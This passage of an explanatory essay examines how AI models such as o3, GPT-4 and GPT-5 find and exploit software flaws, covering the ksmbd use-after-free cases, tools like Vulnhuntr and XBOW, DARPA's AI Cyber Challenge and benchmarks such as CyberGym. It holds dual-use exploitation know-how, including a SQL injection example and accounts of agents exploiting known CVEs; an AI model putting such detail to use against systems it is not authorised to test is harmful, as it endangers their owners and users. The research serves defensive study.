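Heelan had missed this himself. His fix for the Kerberos flaw set the same pointer to null after the release. When he read o3's report, he realized that the logoff code already did this and was vulnerable anyway. Red Hat's *Bug 2367536 (CVE-2025-37924)* (2025) records the follow-up to his fix, which received its own vulnerability number because another thread could use the record between its release and the pointer being set to null.

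He had even exploited the sharing of sessions between connections in an earlier ksmbd flaw, but did not think of it this time. When he reread o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw, he found his own inadequate fix in some of them, while others included the point that a second connection would defeat it. A person or a model can fail to apply a fact they have learned, and running o3 repeatedly gave it several chances to apply this one.

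The kernel's developers confirmed o3's account. Their description, in NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), gives the example of another connection joining the session while ksmbd is releasing it. The case therefore provides evidence that the SQLite find did not, because o3 derived this flaw from the source alone, without a failed test to explain.

o3 is very unlikely to have recalled either flaw from its training data. MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025) shows that the Kerberos flaw's CVE number dates from 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, and that the flaw's description became public on 1 May. The logoff flaw was unknown until o3 found it.

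### Repeated attempts and false reports

A success rate of 8% sounds low, and some readers said so. In ohrv's discussion thread about the post on the forum Lobsters, a commenter called grayhatter objected that Heelan was using the word "find" very loosely. But a searcher can run a model many times. If each run finds a flaw with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n runs miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one run finds it is therefore

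1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. At p = 0.08 this is 36 runs, and at p = 0.01 it is 299.

| Model and code | Observed rate | Runs for a 95% chance | Tokens of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8% | 36 | about 1 million |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3% | 99 | about 2.7 million |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1% | 299 | about 30 million |

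So with less than four times as much code, o3 needed about thirty times as much input to find the flaw. These estimates are rough, especially the last, because a single success in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5%. They also apply only to the Kerberos flaw. Willison (2025), in a note on Heelan's post, gives 1 in 100 as the rate for the new flaw as well, but Heelan states that figure only for the Kerberos flaw. Heelan mentions one report of the new flaw, which is consistent with Willison's reading but doesn't confirm it.

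The formula also assumes that someone will recognize the correct report. Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50 but did not explain how he had counted. At that ratio, 299 runs with a 1% success rate would produce, on average, three correct reports and about 150 false ones. Heelan would need ten minutes to explain the Kerberos flaw to a colleague. If rejecting each false report took as long, a person would spend 25 hours on them. With the smaller selection of code, 36 runs would produce about three correct reports and ten false ones, and rejecting the false ones at the same speed would take under two hours.

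Extra runs cost only money and can be done in parallel, but each false report takes up an expert's time. Rejecting one can also be harder than confirming a real flaw, because the expert must show that something elsewhere in the code prevents the error. Heelan admits that with so many false reports, he might not have read each one carefully enough to notice o3's better fix.

Others had the same trouble on a larger scale. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026) reports that in 2025 people typically asked a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write a report. This sometimes worked very well but mostly produced unusable reports, which flooded the programmes that pay for vulnerabilities.

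False reports matter less when they can be checked automatically. Heelan told a reader that if there is some way to verify the answers, it doesn't matter if 99% of them are nonsense. *OpenAnt* (2026) reports that an open-source system with such a check found previously unknown vulnerabilities in projects including OpenSSL and WordPress. The system challenges each candidate flaw and then tests it by running code, which its developers say substantially reduced false reports. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, from early 2026, Heelan thought that people could already find more vulnerabilities by using more tokens. He wrote that automating such work on a large scale requires an agent that can search without help and a fast, accurate verifier that involves no human.

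The logoff flaw would be hard to verify this way. A sanitizer detects the error only if the two connections reach the right lines in the right order, so a test that finds no error does not show that the report is false.

### The objection from similarity

Ryan, a commenter on Heelan's post, argued that language models do not reason about or understand code and only predict which characters come next. He was not surprised that the new flaw was "semantically related" to the one Heelan was using as a test. Both flaws release the same user record too early, and Heelan called them similar.

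Heelan replied that he used words like "reasoning" without claiming the model had human qualities. He said "solve" would do just as well, and that he would say the same of a fuzzer that handled a similar problem. He found it more useful to treat a language model, like fuzzing, as a way to draw samples from a distribution and check them. He addressed the dispute over words and the practical value of the results, but not the similarity itself.

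The resemblance could have helped o3 only through its prompt or its training. Each run started afresh, and Heelan's account of the prompt includes no description of the Kerberos flaw. The run that reported the logoff flaw had also not found the Kerberos flaw. The errors differ too, since one can explain the Kerberos flaw by following a single request through a function that fails to replace a record. The logoff code does clear its pointer, so explaining that flaw requires considering a second connection and identifying what the server fails to wait for.

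Training is harder to rule out. Public vulnerability records from 2023 list other ksmbd flaws in which a logoff clashed with another command, including CVE-2023-32257. If these records were in o3's training data, they could have made the logoff code look suspicious. The description of CVE-2023-32257 mentions only a lack of proper locking on an unnamed object, so o3 would still have had to work out from the code which object was at risk and why the wait did not protect it.

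The similarity matters more for how Heelan set up the search. He asked for use-after-free flaws in ksmbd's session code because he knew it contained one. As in variant analysis, he was searching a promising area for a promising kind of error. In the Lobsters thread, the commenter river compared the experiment to adjusting a prompt until a model gives an answer you already know. That is a fair warning about the 8%, though Heelan said he had not run enough tests to tune the prompt. The warning does not apply to the logoff flaw, because Heelan did not already know about it.

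Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB* (2026) describes another use-after-free in ksmbd caused by the same wrong assumption. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw, and the company reported it in March 2026. A logoff again waited only for requests on its own connection while a second connection was still working, but this time ksmbd released the settings of a shared folder instead of the user record. Heelan's post had been public for more than nine months by then, so Mythos Preview may have trained on a detailed explanation of nearly the same error. The 2026 find is therefore weaker evidence than o3's that a model can find such flaws without writeups.

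### What the class name and the chosen code contributed

Because the prompt named use-after-free flaws, the model could look for each place where the code releases memory and check whether anything might still use it. Without the name, it would also have had to look for missing permission checks, overflows and many other kinds of flaw. Heelan did not run the test without naming the class, so nobody knows how far the rate would have fallen. But the hint is only a few words long and, like the code change in the SQLite search, it came from the prompt, not from training.

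The fall from 8 runs to 1 suggests how much the choice of code also mattered. However, the new flaw turned up in the larger, less selective set. By a later experiment's count, ksmbd's directory had 26,400 lines, so the 12,000 lines o3 received were a little under half of the module. Heelan had chosen the module and the main file but had not picked out the logoff function.

That experiment was a replication on the Kerberos flaw with newer models. In *slice*, a post from later in 2025, noperator used CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for patterns without running it. CodeQL's standard checks for use-after-free found nothing. noperator then wrote a much more permissive query, which produced 1,722 candidates. Limiting the depth of function calls to three left 217. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, checked whether each candidate was plausible and passed on about nine. The larger GPT-5 then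 analyzed those and, in most runs, kept only the Kerberos flaw. The procedure found the flaw in 10 of 10 runs, at an average cost of $3.35.

Going from 8 in 100 to 10 in 10 is a large improvement, but both the model and the method had changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed. noperator was also looking for a flaw that was already public. He named the class in advance, kept Heelan's depth of three, and could check that his query's 1,722 candidates included the right one. GPT-5 could have recalled the flaw if its training data reached May 2025, although the small model's task of sorting 217 candidates did not depend on recall.

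In a talk titled *on the money*, noperator explained the idea behind the tool: if the right minimal context would let a person see a vulnerability, it might let a model see it too. Tests on other flaws suggest that the choice of context still mattered in 2026. In one case from Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 missed a flaw in all eight attempts when given the whole file, but identified the correct function in seven of eight when given individual functions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all eight attempts either way, so selecting the right code does not make up for every weakness in a model.

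In his experiment, noperator relied mostly on a query and a small model to choose what to show GPT-5, starting from a definition of use-after-free. A previously unknown flaw would test the method better. One of the ten runs reported a second possible use-after-free in a different part of ksmbd, but when he published, noperator had not yet checked whether it was real.

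## Injection flaws in web software

The flaws in SQLite and ksmbd were all memory corruption. Memory corruption is less common in web applications because most of them use languages such as Python, PHP and JavaScript, which manage memory automatically. Injection is a more typical problem because web applications constantly build text for other programs to interpret, such as queries for a database or pages for a browser, and some of that text comes from untrusted users.

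The invented Python fragment below shows two ways to look up a customer's email address by surname. Both use SQL, a language for querying databases.

```python
# Version 1: joins strings
db.execute("SELECT email FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'")

# Version 2: passes a parameter
db.execute("SELECT email FROM customers WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

Both versions work for a customer named Smith. For O'Brien, version 1 sends the database this query:

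```sql
SELECT email FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

In SQL, an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text. If a program puts a customer's surname, O'Brien, directly into a query, the database takes `O` as the whole surname and tries to read `Brien'` as code, which fails because it isn't valid SQL. An attacker could instead enter valid SQL after the apostrophe and change what the query does.

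In version 2, the database receives the query with a placeholder in it and receives the surname separately, as a value. Nothing in the surname can end the text early, because the database doesn't parse the surname as SQL.

### From the database to the shell and the browser

Researchers use "source" for the point where untrusted data enters a program and "sink" for the point where an interpreter processes it. To find an injection flaw, a reader follows the data from source to sink and checks whether anything along the way stops the interpreter from treating the data as code. This procedure works for different interpreters.

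| Flaw | What interprets the data | What part of the data can become | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | The database | Part of a query | Parameters |
| Command injection | The operating system's command shell | A command on the server | Starting the program directly, without a shell |
| Cross-site scripting | Another visitor's browser | A script in the page | Escaping, which makes the browser display special characters as text |

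A reader who understands the first row needs only a shell manual and an HTML reference to work out the other two.

Judging whether the protections work is harder. Many web frameworks automatically escape text they insert into a page, as their manuals explain, but let programmers switch this off. A filter written for one application may block the usual way of starting a script but miss another that browsers also accept. Security researchers have described such gaps in writeups for years, so a model that had never read any of these writeups might do worse at this step.

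### Vulnhuntr: following calls through Python code

In October 2024, the security company Protect AI released Vulnhuntr, a free tool that uses Anthropic's Claude models to trace data through Python programs, as Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024) reported. Protect AI describes the procedure:

1. The tool searches a project for files that probably handle input from remote users.
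2. The model reads one of these files in full and lists possible flaws from seven classes, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting.
3. For each possible flaw, the model requests the next function it needs and quotes the line that uses it. An ordinary code parser finds the function and supplies its source.
4. When the model has the whole path from user input to server output, it writes an analysis, a proof of concept and a confidence score.

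Heelan had to choose how many levels of function calls to include before giving o3 any code, whereas Vulnhuntr's model selects what to read next and so can follow a path of any length.

Protect AI reported more than a dozen zero-days in open-source AI projects after running the tool for a few hours. All could be exploited remotely, and each project had more than 10,000 GitHub stars (user bookmarks). A copy of the tool's documentation on Kali Linux Tutorials lists cross-site scripting in ComfyUI, remote code execution (running an attacker's code on the server) in Ragflow, and server-side request forgery (making the server send requests to addresses a user chooses) in FastChat. Protect AI withheld details of unfixed flaws that had been reported less than 90 days earlier.

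There is little independent confirmation of these flaws. Starlog, a secondary source, matches the ComfyUI flaw to CVE-2024-10099. A CVE number identifies a reported flaw but does not prove that anyone else reproduced it, so the total depends mainly on Protect AI's own account. The published outputs also contain mistakes. In one, the model found a real flaw in how the program handled file names but wrote that an attacker could use it to read files on the server. An editor's note corrects this to overwriting files.

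Some of the model's knowledge of filters probably came from the prompt. One output mentions considering exploit methods "using the provided bypass techniques", which suggests that the prompt listed known ways round common defences. Such a list supplies the kind of knowledge found in exploit writeups at run time. In that case, however, the model had found no defences to bypass. The program ran users' code without restrictions, so the flaw followed directly from the definition of injection.

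In another output, the model flagged a program's file path checks as possibly inadequate, with a confidence score of 7 out of 10. Its proof of concept was a list of several variations to try in turn. These resemble tricks that have defeated other filters, but the model did not show from the code that any of them would work here. Its conclusion was less certain because it relied on known techniques.

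Protect AI also fine-tuned several models, training them further to recognise flaws. Its bounty programme for AI software had supplied hundreds of examples of code before and after a security fix, and its engineers combined these with public collections for the training. The fine-tuned models raised a great many false alarms and missed flaws that spanned more than one file. The company got better results by showing an ordinary model the relevant code.

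This is only weak evidence against the value of writeups, because code samples contain little of the explanation found in a writeup, and the original models had presumably read many writeups already. The tool's flexibility is more informative. Protect AI's researchers could add a flaw class by editing the prompts, and they found more zero-days after adding three classes.

### XBOW: testing live websites

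The start-up XBOW tested its AI system on live web applications, often without access to their source code. It did so through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for a reward. The system reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking in June 2025, according to *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard* (Abdullahi, 2025). By August it was first worldwide, according to the company's announcement, *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025).

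XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports nearly 1,060 submissions, with the outcomes below. These are the vendor's own figures.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (acknowledged, mostly without a fix) | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative (no action required) | 209 |
| Not applicable (mostly closed by XBOW's own team) | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

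Companies accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 reports that were not new or awaiting review. Another 208 (23%) were duplicates, most of them probably real flaws that somebody else had reported first, as in the rediscovery studies. XBOW claims that the companies confirmed every submission, but its own counts contradict this. However, many of the reports marked informative went to companies whose rules excluded the kind of flaw XBOW had found. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a different total, 285 vulnerabilities, without explaining the difference.

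People set up XBOW's system and reviewed its findings, although the company calls it fully autonomous. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that a person gives the system a web address and perhaps login details, and it then works alone. XBOW's security team reviewed every finding before submission, because HackerOne requires this for automated tools. The acceptance rate therefore measures the system and its reviewers together. The ranking also rewards volume, and XBOW can scan thousands of applications at once, so first place does not show that it would find more than a skilled person on any one site.

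Automatic checks removed many false findings before the reviewers saw them. For cross-site scripting, an automated browser visits the page and records whether the injected script runs. Like a sanitizer for memory corruption, this check tests directly for the behavior that defines the flaw. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an AI researcher at XBOW, has argued against trusting a language model's claim that it has found a vulnerability, although XBOW says some of its checks use a language model.

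Without source code, the system can't follow data from source to sink. It has to send input, study the response and infer what the application did in between. It can recognize success from the definition of injection, but to choose what to try after a filter blocks its first attempt, it needs to know how common frameworks and filters behave. XBOW's results therefore probably depended more on writeups than those of Vulnhuntr, which could read the filter. However, XBOW also used its HackerOne work to collect records of the system's runs for improving its models, so a developer can produce such training material without published writeups.

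### CVE-2026-1731: exploited within four days

On 31 January 2026, AI agents from the security company Hacktron found a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software, according to Intel 471's *CVE-2026-1731* (2026). IT departments use this software to control other people's computers. The flaw let an attacker run commands on the server without logging in. Hacktron's founders, Jaiswal and Pedhapati, reported a severity score of 9.9 out of 10 in *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust* and counted about 11,000 installations reachable from the internet.

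Hacktron attributes the find to variant analysis but does not name the earlier flaw it started from. Rapid7 (2026), a security company that reproduced the flaw, observed that it was in the same endpoint (an address at which the server accepts requests) as CVE-2024-12356, which attackers had exploited as a zero-day. The older flaw is therefore the obvious candidate for the starting point. If the agents did start there, they had a public record of where to look, but they still had to establish that a second route to the shell existed. The model could have learned of the older flaw in training, or Hacktron could equally have put it in the prompt.

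BeyondTrust announced the flaw on 6 February, after patching the systems it hosts itself. The public record, reproduced in GCVE (2026), classifies it as "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an OS Command", that is, command injection. Hacktron withheld the technical details to give customers time to install the patch. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven.

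Withholding the writeup thus gave customers very little time. But the attackers may not have worked out the flaw from the patch. Rapid7 wrote about its reproduction of the flaw before it knew of any attacks, so the attackers may have learned the details Hacktron withheld from someone else's technical analysis.

The attacks feature in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a study of disclosures from January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that 50% of the flaws Google judged AI had probably found allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium risk and 39% low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium, so the groups differed mainly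 in their split between low and medium risk.

Google thinks the difference arises largely because researchers often point their agents at critical infrastructure. It also warns that public records undercount flaws found by AI because there is no standard label for them. The figures therefore do not show that models are better at finding dangerous flaws than harmless ones, or what the models learned in training.

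Fast attacks on AI-found flaws are not yet common. Google called them an early indicator, not an established trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). A separate analysis by the company VulnCheck found that 1% of AI-found flaws had been exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

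### Logic flaws and unwritten rules

In a logic flaw, the code runs as written but allows something it shouldn't. Unlike injection, this doesn't require data to be treated as a command. The missing permission check described at the start is one example. A reader can't identify such a flaw by tracing data alone, because the rule being broken may not be in the code and has to be inferred from what the software is for.

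GitHub's Security Lab built an AI system that makes this inference a separate step. A model first divides a project into components and records what each is for, where outside input enters and what users can normally do. It then suggests likely kinds of flaw. Another task, starting afresh, checks each suggestion against the source code and must cite the file and line. Purpose matters for injection too, since a tool built to run any script a user provides is not vulnerable merely because it does so.

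The researchers had reported more than 80 vulnerabilities when they described the system. The disclosed cases vary in how much the code reveals about the rule:

- In Outline, a program for shared documents, adding a group to a document required only permission to edit it (CVE-2025-64487). The equivalent operation for individual users required permission to manage users. The inconsistency was visible in the code and pointed to the intended rule.
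- In WooCommerce, software for online shops, signed-in customers could see orders placed by guests, including names and addresses (CVE-2025-15033). The rule against this follows from what a shop is and what its customers expect.
- In Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, the login code did not wait for the result of a password check (CVE-2026-28514). It tested a promise, JavaScript's placeholder for a result that is not ready yet, and JavaScript treats every promise as true. Anyone who knows that rule of the language and the purpose of a password can derive the flaw.

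These derivations require only general knowledge about shops, passwords and shared documents, not an account of an earlier exploit. Experience still helped the researchers choose targets. After finding the WooCommerce flaw, they ran the system on other shop software and found similar flaws in Spree and two other programs.

Criminals have probably also used AI to find a logic flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an exploit that bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool because a developer had written an unjustified exception into the code. Google was highly confident that a model had helped, judging by the style of the exploit script, which included an invented severity score. Google considers current models good at noticing such contradictions but says they struggle with the complicated permission systems of large organizations.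 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has also found logic flaws.

The same report contains the clearest sign that old cases might help with this kind of search. Google saw attackers experimenting with a plug-in for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that supplies knowledge distilled from more than 85,000 vulnerability cases collected by the Chinese bounty platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016. According to Google, the plug-in steers a model towards logic flaws that it might not otherwise prioritize. This is a judgement rather than a measured gain, and it concerns where a model looks first. The model still has to work out from the program itself who should be allowed to do what.

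## Tests that rule out memory: planted flaws and withheld descriptions

Each case so far concerns one system and a handful of flaws. A benchmark covers many flaws, and its designers can control how much information a model has about them. Some designers have planted new flaws in real software, some have withheld the description of a known flaw, and some have compared results on flaws that became public before and after a model's training cutoff. All three methods limit what a model can recall, but none removes exploit writeups from the training data.

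### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, in which teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, explains that DARPA's previous contest of this kind, held from 2014 to 2016, used simplified programs on an artificial computer platform. This time the organizers chose real C and Java projects, including the file transfer program curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox.

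The organizers wrote most of the flaws themselves so that they could not have been in any model's training data. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final in *SoK*, using the organizers' records, the finalists' code and discussions with every finalist team. Systems had to search a whole project for 33 of the planted flaws. For the other 30, they received a recent code change and had to find the flaw it introduced. To prove it had found a flaw, a system submitted an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, which the organizers could check by running the program on that input.

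| Round | Planted flaws | Found by at least one team | Patched by at least one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) |
| Final, August 2025 | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |

The semifinal counts come from DARPA (2024), and the final counts from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first put the number of planted flaws in the final at 70, so the slides in its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* give 77% found and 61% patched. It later corrected the total to 63, which raised both percentages although the teams' results did not change. The 68% patched is 43 of all 63 planted flaws. The 2025 announcement describes it as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, but 43 of those 54 would be 80%.

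The improvement between the rounds had several causes besides better models. The seven finalists were the best of 42 teams and had another year to develop their systems. The organizers also changed the semifinal rule that a team had to prove a flaw itself before earning points for a patch, which had held back systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws.

Because the software was real, the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal they found one in SQLite, which later led Project Zero to choose that program for Big Sleep. In the final, DARPA counted 18, 6 in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and the teams supplied patches for 11. The maintainers of one project independently found and fixed one of these flaws during the contest. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched, and every finalist had found at least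 one. The organizers had included eight tasks with no planted flaw to see whether the systems would find real ones.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to its slides, a successful task could be a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on somebody else's report, or a set of linked findings, so $152 is not the cost of finding a flaw. The slides give total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. That comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws, although the money also paid for patches and for seven teams to search the same programs.

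### How much came from fuzzing

Every finalist used fuzzers as well as language models, so the 86% is not a score for models alone. To find out how much ordinary fuzzing could do, Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzers without any model on the programs with the planted flaws. They did three runs, each using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per fuzz target.

| Language | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing alone | Found by finalists but not by fuzzing alone |
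|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 |

By subtraction, a fuzzer could also have found 32 of the 54 flaws that the finalists found, so at most 22 can be credited to models as flaws that plain fuzzing would have missed. Most of these were in Java programs, where fuzzers did badly partly because the inputs had to follow strict formats.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the models, because nearly all the teams had added models to their fuzzers and few had improved the fuzzers in other ways. Three of the systems consisted largely of basic fuzzing and a language model, yet each found several flaws that fuzzing alone did not. Zhang and colleagues inferred this from how the teams built their systems, rather than by comparing the same systems with and without the models.

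The flaws support the inference. Some could be reached only with a well-formed file of a particular type, or only after the program had decompressed or decoded its input. Random changes nearly always make such an input invalid, as they do with SQL queries, but a model can read the code to learn what format the program expects and write a short script to produce it. The systems failed when the input had to pass through several cryptographic steps, because the models' small errors added up.

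The hints also helped. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had received the code change that contained the flaw, a stronger clue than Big Sleep had in SQLite, where the flaw was outside the change. The changes with planted flaws ran from 163 to about 1,400 lines, far less to search than a whole project.

Two of the finalists took nearly opposite approaches. Theori, which came third, relied mainly on models. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes its leader, Tyler Nighswander, as saying that the system would still function without its non-AI part. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used models only for supporting work such as writing starting inputs. It earned 70.1 points for finding flaws, while Theori earned 54.3 and the overall winner, Team Atlanta, earned 79.6. But Theori scored highest for Java alone, with 31.6 points to 42-b3yond-6ug's 21.1,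 which is consistent with the table, where fuzzers were weakest in Java.

The points are only a rough guide to ability because several systems broke down during the six-day final. Theori's system and that of the runner-up, Trail of Bits, both stalled, probably after one project filled their disks. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system made over 100,000 requests to language models. The team avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it believed a cheaper model is good enough if engineers first divide the work into small, well-defined tasks.

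### What planted flaws leave open

Planting a flaw rules out only one of the four kinds of text that a model might have learned from, a record of that flaw. The organizers based most of the planted flaws on past N-days, and a model may well have read about the originals. The 63 flaws covered 34 types in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, including memory corruption, command injection and path traversal, in which a file name leads outside the folder a program is supposed to use. The planted flaws were new examples of known classes, so the contest did not test whether a system could discover a new class.

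Four of the seven teams also put guidance on particular flaw classes into the prompts of the agents that tried to prove a flaw. These agents therefore had definitions of those classes even if their models had not learned them in training.

A planted flaw may also look artificial. Zhang and colleagues mention three planted backdoors that the organizers had labelled with the word "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking competition. Their point is that patching one meant just deleting it, but the label could also have shown a model where to look. At least two of the three are among the 22 that fuzzing missed. Even with the label, a system still had to work out an input that reached the backdoor. The 25 unplanted flaws found in the final don't have this problem, so they are better evidence in that respect, though there are fewer of them.

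### An agent with and without the CVE description

Researchers can test many more flaws by using real ones that are already public, withholding the descriptions so that the system isn't told the answer. In the best-known comparison, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 known flaws, mostly in web applications. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a terminal, a web browser, web search and a detailed prompt. With the description from the public CVE record, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts, with an average success rate of 40% per attempt. Without the description, it exploited one (7%).

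Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, but their other figures suggest that it had trouble with both. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but could exploit only one of them. So the description seems to have helped with more than finding the flaw. It may also have named the component or the conditions that an exploit needed.

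Memory probably explains little of this. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training cutoff in November 2023, and the agent exploited nine of them (82%) when given the description. The paper says the agent identified 55.6% of these later flaws without a description. That equals five out of nine but no whole number out of eleven, so it may refer only to the nine that the agent had exploited with the description. If so, none of the five flaws it identified could have been in GPT-4's training data. But the agent also had web search, and every flaw was public by the time of the test, so it might have found the descriptions online.

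The fall from 87% to 7% measures the effect of withholding the CVE description from the agent, not the effect of removing writeups from training. The underlying model had the same training in both conditions. A CVE description covers the very flaw the agent has to exploit, while most writeups in a training set are about other flaws, so the agent cannot learn from them what is wrong with this particular program. Filtering the training data would not recreate the 7% condition for N-days, because a user can still put a public description or patch into the prompt.

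### CyberGym: four amounts of help

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that lets researchers vary how much help the agent gets. It contains 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, nearly all of them memory errors in C and C++ programs, which OSS-Fuzz found between 2017 and April 2025. The agent must produce a proof of concept. It succeeds if its input crashes the version of the program before the fix but not the version after it, which shows that the agent triggered the intended flaw.

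| Level | What the agent receives | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code from before the fix | Searching for an unknown flaw |
| 1 | The code and a short description of the flaw | Working from a public report |
| 2 | All of that, and the list of functions that were running at the crash | Working from a report that gives the exact location |
| 3 | All of that, and the patch with the fixed code | Studying a patch that many users have yet to install |

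GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0. At level 1 it succeeded on 141 of the 1,507, or 9.4%, and the additional information at levels 2 and 3 raised the rate further. The descriptions have a median length of only 24 words, yet they made success about 2.7 times as likely. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because an agent at level 0 gets no credit for finding some other flaw in the same program, while at level 1 the description identifies the flaw that counts.

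The best results in 2025 were also low. At level 1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 flaws when it was allowed to reason at length. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 7.7% on the same sample. Its training was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how much it could reason before acting.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 920 flaws from the same source. In its main setting, the agent receives no description and has to find a flaw, trigger it and write a patch within 90 minutes, usually for no more than $10. The study counted any genuine flaw as a success and recorded separately whether it was the intended one.

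| Model | Triggered a crash | Also patched it and passed the project's tests | The patch also stopped the recorded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Without a description, GPT-5.4 succeeded on the recorded flaw about as often as GPT-5 had triggered one with a description the year before, even though GPT-5.4 also had to write a patch. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of tasks differ. The wide gap between the first and last columns shows how much a strict match can leave out. The projects had a median of about 613,000 lines of code, and an agent searching one freely often found and fixed something other than the recorded flaw.

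Shi and colleagues' account of how successful agents worked makes it less certain that nothing leaked. The agents reportedly began by taking keywords, such as function names, from a vulnerability description, which should not have been available in the setting with no description. The account may come from a different version of the task, but Shi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

CyberGym's strongest evidence against recall is probably its search for zero-days. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects without giving them any descriptions. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and GPT-5 caused 56. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 7 zero-days from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5. Both models found four of the same zero-days, so the total was 25 different flaws in projects that OSS-Fuzz supports.

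Withholding a description does not rule out memory if the flaw is old and famous. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 430 tasks, built mainly to measure when models refuse security requests. In its analysis stage, the model receives the vulnerable code without a description and has to explain what is wrong. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up the answer as GPT-4 perhaps could in 2024. But 135 of the tasks come from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, and one of the paper's examples is a PHP flaw with a 2016 CVE number. A model may well have read the advisory, the patch and the exploit in training. The three open models in the study succeeded on 62% to 68% of the safe requests whose answers the researchers could check. For analysis tasks, the researchers also told the models which files to search. The scores are useful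 for comparing models, but readers cannot tell from them whether a model worked out a flaw from the code or remembered it.

### Flaws disclosed before and after the training cutoff

To test for recall in such collections, researchers can compare a model's results on flaws made public before and after its training cutoff. A model that is repeating its training data should do worse on the later flaws. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for four models on CyberGym, and Shi and colleagues made it for two more in 2026. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the cutoff had no effect.

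| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CyberGym | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1, CyberGym | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, CyberGym | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini, CyberGym | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit, CyberGym-E2E | 19.4% | 18.8% | 1.00 |
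| Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit, CyberGym-E2E | 34.2% | 34.8% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2, $10 limit, CyberGym-E2E | 21.7% | 13.0% | 0.19 |

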